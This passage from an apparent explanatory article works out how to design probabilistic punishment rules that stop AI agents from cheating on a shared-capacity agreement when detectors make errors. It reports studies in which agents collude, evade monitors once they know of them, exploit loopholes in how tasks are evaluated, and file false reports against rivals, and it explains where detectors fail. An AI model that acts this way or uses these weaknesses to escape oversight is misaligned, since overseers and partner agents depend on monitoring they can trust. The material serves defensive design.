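|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 11.2% | 25.8% | 29% | 1.57 |
| 200 | 100 | 9.0% | 35.6% | 12% | 1.80 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 6.5% | 35.6% | 10% | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.5% | 41.9% | 8% | 1.86 |

With the smallest log, uncertainty causes a loss of about 0.3 per period, more than twice the loss from false alarms when the rates are known. Logging a few hundred compliant periods and 100 staged cheats removes most of that loss. If overloads cluster in busy hours, the designer needs a longer log, because neighbouring periods provide much of the same information.

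Each staged cheat lowers the agents' combined payoff from 4 to 2, so 100 of them would lower it by 200 in total, while the whole agreement is worth at most 80 to the pair at δ = 0.95. The designer therefore has to stage the cheats on a copy of the service, whose traffic may differ from the real service's, or divide them among many pairs of agents.

### What current detectors achieve

Published error rates for detectors of misbehaving AI agents vary widely. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees of three to eight language-model agents that debated two options and then voted. In some committees, a hidden group had instructions to push through the option that the evidence did not support. Mohsin and Rahman set each detector's threshold so that it falsely flagged 1 per cent of honest committees, and scored the debate before the vote.

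Two of the detectors in the table are probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The last two columns are inferences, calculated by putting each pair of error rates into the value formula with the throttling agents' payoffs.

| Detector | Collusion attempts detected | V | Punishment probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reader of the agents' public positions | 5% | 1.75 | 75% |
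| Best language-model judge | 25% | 1.96 | 11% |
| Probe trained on agents' own decisions | 45% | 1.98 | 6% |
| Probe that mostly reads the instruction | 86% | 1.99 | 3% |

The probe trained on agents' own decisions catches as many cheats as the overload alarm and raises a fifth as many false alarms. The other probe appears to do even better, but much of its success comes from detecting that an agent has been told to collude, whether or not it does.

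A threat of punishment deters an agent only if the agent's own choice changes its chance of being punished. Mohsin and Rahman re-implemented AcMAS, a published detector, and it flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 19 per cent of agents with no special instruction. Those rates would support a V of about 1.72. But the detector also flagged 85 per cent of agents that were told to collude and refused. An agent deciding whether to obey faces a likelihood ratio of 88 to 85, or about 1.04, which is far below the 1.5 that the throttling agents need, so no punishment probability would deter that agent.

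Agents may also choose a form of cheating that the detector misses. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to spot safety violations in code, such as insecure programs. It missed none of them and raised false alarms on 3 per cent of harmless answers. But it missed 86 per cent of cases where the misbehaviour was exploiting loopholes in how a coding task was evaluated. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 3 per cent, the throttling agents would need a punishment probability of about 28 per cent to deter loophole exploitation, compared with only 3 per cent for safety violations. The designer therefore has to set the probability using the miss rate for the least detectable form of cheating that would benefit an agent.

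Detectors built on staged misbehaviour may also miss misbehaviour that nobody asked for. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reports that one probe caught every case of collusion through hidden messages at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. But three probes did no better than chance on agents that had colluded without being told to.

### When agents adapt to the rule

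Designers usually measure error rates before the rule exists, when nobody has a reason to hide cheating. In Mohsin and Rahman's tests, one version of the instruction-reading probe caught 87 per cent of attempts. The rate fell to 71 per cent when the agents knew a monitor was reading their messages and internal states, and to 55 per cent when colluders were also told to evade it. False alarms also fell almost to zero.

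With the throttling payoffs, the punishment probability needs to be about 3.1 per cent at the original error rates and about 4.8 per cent at the final ones. If the rule stayed at 3.1 per cent after an agent learned to evade the probe, the agent would expect to lose only 0.64 for each gain of 1. Resetting the alarm threshold recovered much of the lost detection, but these agents evaded the monitor only because their prompts told them to, and agents trained against it might evade it better.

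The remedy is to measure the error rates on agents that know the rule and are trying to beat it, and to repeat the tests after deployment. Besides the cost of testing, recalibrating on live traffic creates a new risk. If all the agents cheat a little, the cheating would look normal and the threshold would rise to allow it.

A secret rule would not work well, because a penalty can't deter agents that don't know about it. Some agents also keep no memory between sessions. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that share a knowledge base, therefore lets agents and their operators look up the rules and their own standing at any time. In the simulated market of *Institutional AI* (2026), each firm's prompt states its current penalty and how many clean rounds it needs for relief.

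### When detectors fail together

A designer might require two detectors to sound before an alarm counts. If each had the original error rates and their errors were independent, both would sound in 0.25 per cent of compliant periods and 20 per cent of periods with a cheat. V would rise to 1.99, with a punishment probability of 13 per cent.

Language models make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten language-model judges choose the better of two answers and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. By one standard measure, the ten provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were more accurate, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56.

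If the two overload detectors were correlated to that degree, both would sound in about 2.9 per cent of compliant periods and 34 per cent of periods when an agent cheats. Agents that assumed independence and kept the 13 per cent rule would average 1.86, less than they would with one detector and the right probability. The 0.56 figure comes from a different task, so this calculation shows only how large the error could be.

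Buying the second detector from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies were about as correlated as models from one company. Adding five smaller open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90 to 91.5 per cent. A majority vote of just the three leading models from different companies was right 93.3 per cent of the time.

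The designer should measure how often the detectors err together instead of multiplying their separate error rates. This takes a long log, because a joint false-alarm rate of 0.25 per cent means one joint false alarm every 400 periods on average. The designer also chooses how many detectors must agree. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) studies the same choice for military alliances that vote on retaliation, where a voting rule that makes retaliation more credible can also make mistaken escalation more likely.

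Shared components can also make separate agreements fail at the same moment. Suppose 1,000 pairs of agents use the same detector and the same published number for their draws. On average, 3.5 pairs are punished by mistake per period, the same as if every pair had its own detector and draw. But if a false alarm reaches all the pairs at once, all 1,000 agreements end together, after about 285 periods on average. Combining the published number with each pair's name would give every pair its own draw with almost no extra computation.

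### When someone sets off the alarm on purpose

An outsider can set off the alarm by flooding the service with requests. Each alarm lowers each agent's expected payoff by 2.5 under any of the efficient rules. Under permanent punishment, an outsider that caused an overload every period would end the agreement after about 14 periods and could then stop. With short punishments, it would have to keep attacking, because cooperation would resume once it stopped.

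The agents could ignore alarms that coincide with heavy outside traffic, but an agent that wanted to cheat would then wait for busy hours, which weakens deterrence when capacity is most valuable. Signed request counts from the service, which outsiders cannot forge, avoid this problem but require the agents to trust the service.

Tests can set off alarms too. Baliga and colleagues describe a 2018 case in which the Michigan Democratic Party hired hackers to simulate a Russian attack, and the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to enter its voter database. A designer who stages cheating on the live service needs a way to cancel the resulting alarms without letting real cheaters pass off their cheating as a test.

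When reports from other agents trigger punishment, rivals have a motive to file false ones. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated agents competing in three settings, including social media marketing and chatbot services. Half of the agents were misbehaving, and some of them were models trained on bad advice and insecure code. Under a rule that removed any reported agent, these models filed false reports against competitors without having been trained to do so. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the rule removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as misbehaving ones.

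Ye and Steinhardt then tried several remedies:

- **A small model checks each report.** This improved the results almost everywhere, but false reporters lost nothing and could try again.
- **The rule removes anyone whose report fails the check.** It did best in several settings with openly abusive agents. In one setting it did worse than removing agents at random, because honest agents sometimes make mistakes.
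- **Each false report reduces the weight of the reporter's later reports, by more each time.** This was first or second in 11 of 12 settings.

The last rule starts every reporter at a weight of two thirds. If the penalty factor is 3, one false report halves the weight, and six accurate reports restore it. After a second false report, restoring it takes 18 accurate reports in all. An honest reporter with weak evidence therefore has a reason not to report.

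Fees have the same drawback. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), an agent pays 1 to file a complaint, receives 3 if the accused is found guilty and pays a further 2 if the complaint is false or invalid. If every failed complaint counts as invalid, complaining is profitable only when the chance of a guilty finding exceeds 60 per cent. An agent that has seen a single overload alarm is much less sure than that.

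### When retaliation outruns correction

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) define conflict between parties with partly shared interests as any outcome that could be improved for one party without harming another. By that definition, every false punishment of the throttling agents is a conflict. The paper also warns that delegating decisions to AI agents could increase the speed and scale of conflict. Its case studies include automated deterrence and the 2010 Flash Crash, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour.

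Shortening the period without lowering the punishment probability makes false punishments more frequent. With hourly periods and a 7 per cent rule, one begins about every 12 days. With periods of a tenth of a second and the same rule, one begins about every half minute. If the alarm's error rates stay the same, the probability must fall to about two in a million to restore the 12-day interval. A three-digit random number is then no longer precise enough for the draw.

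People can prevent a mistaken punishment only if the AI agent waits for their review before acting. In 1998 the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi after attributing attacks on military computers to Iraq. According to Baliga and colleagues, the attackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

The agents could allow a day for review after each alarm, but they should delay the random draw that decides whether to punish, not just the punishment. If they learned that cooperation would end for good in 24 hours, the agreement would have a known final period and both would start cheating immediately. At δ = 0.95, a loss 24 hourly periods away counts for only 29 per cent as much as an immediate one, so the punishment probability must rise to at least 24 per cent. It must rise further if the agents expect reviewers to cancel some punishments.

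Automation also makes the threat of punishment more credible if nobody can talk the program out of carrying it out. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton's research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk on avoiding conflict between very advanced AI systems, also covers credible commitment. A comment on the Effective Altruism Foundation's version gives the example of a state that is gaining power. That state may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep to a peaceful settlement, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now.

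By analogy, an agent due for an upgrade that will reduce its need for the shared service cannot credibly promise to keep throttling. Its partner can work this out, so cooperation may fail before the upgrade. The designer should recalculate R, g and δ before each upgrade and accept that some agreements will not survive it.

### When some agents really do cheat

In the analysis so far, every punished agent has been innocent. Some real agents will cheat whatever the rule, because of bad design or bad instructions, so an alarm is also some evidence that the partner is one of them.

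Suppose 1 per cent of agents always cheat and the rest always comply. Agent A knows that it has complied. The odds that agent B is a cheat start at 1 to 99. Each alarm multiplies those odds by 9, and each period without an alarm multiplies them by 0.55 / 0.95, or about 0.58.

| What A has seen | Chance that B is a habitual cheat |
|---|---|
| 1 alarm in 1 period | 8% |
| 2 alarms in 2 periods | 45% |
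| 3 alarms in 3 periods | 88% |
| 3 alarms in 10 periods | 14% |
| 5 alarms in 10 periods | 97% |

A loses 1 by staying one more period with a cheat, but gives up future payoffs worth about 37.5 by leaving a compliant partner. It therefore does better to stay until the chance that B is a cheat exceeds about 97 per cent. If A initially puts that chance at 1 per cent, the evidence must multiply the odds by about 3,700 to reach this threshold. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a compliant partner ever produces evidence this strong is at most 1 in 3,700. A habitual cheat produces it after about 13 periods on average, whereas the 7 per cent rule takes about 32 periods to punish a habitual cheat.

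This running record cannot replace the lottery, because an agent that cheats in fewer than about 37 per cent of periods will usually look more like a compliant partner over time. A needs the lottery to deter agents that respond to incentives and the record to exclude those that do not. As in block testing, A should restart the record from time to time, although each restart creates another chance of excluding an honest partner by mistake.

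A bad record need not end a relationship permanently. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests that a platform could limit a suspect agent to fewer partners or low-value dealings and watch it more closely. This reduces the harm from a mistake, but an agent can escape its record if it can return under a new name.

### The specification

The steps below are for two agents that share a public alarm. They are inferences from the model and the tests above, and nobody has tried them together.

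1. Write down R, g, δ and the length of a period, and list every form of cheating that pays.
2. Log several hundred compliant periods and stage at least 100 cheats of the kind that is hardest to detect, using agents that know the rule and try to evade it. If several detectors must agree, measure their joint errors.
3. Take the cautious end of each estimate. If g / (ℓ − 1) is close to R or above it, look for better evidence and do not build the rule.
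4. Calculate the punishment probability. If it exceeds 1, the rule cannot work.
5. Prefer short punishments, and give each pair its own public draw. Hold the draw after the agents have acted and a person has had time to look at the alarm, and raise the probability to make up for the delay.
6. Accept only evidence that rivals and outsiders cannot easily forge, and give less weight to anyone who reports falsely.
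7. Keep a separate running record to exclude habitual cheats, and restart it at intervals.
8. Let every agent look up the rule, its own standing and the way back to cooperation.
9. Repeat the calculation whenever the model, the detector, the payoffs or the length of a period changes, or when live alarms depart from the logged rate.
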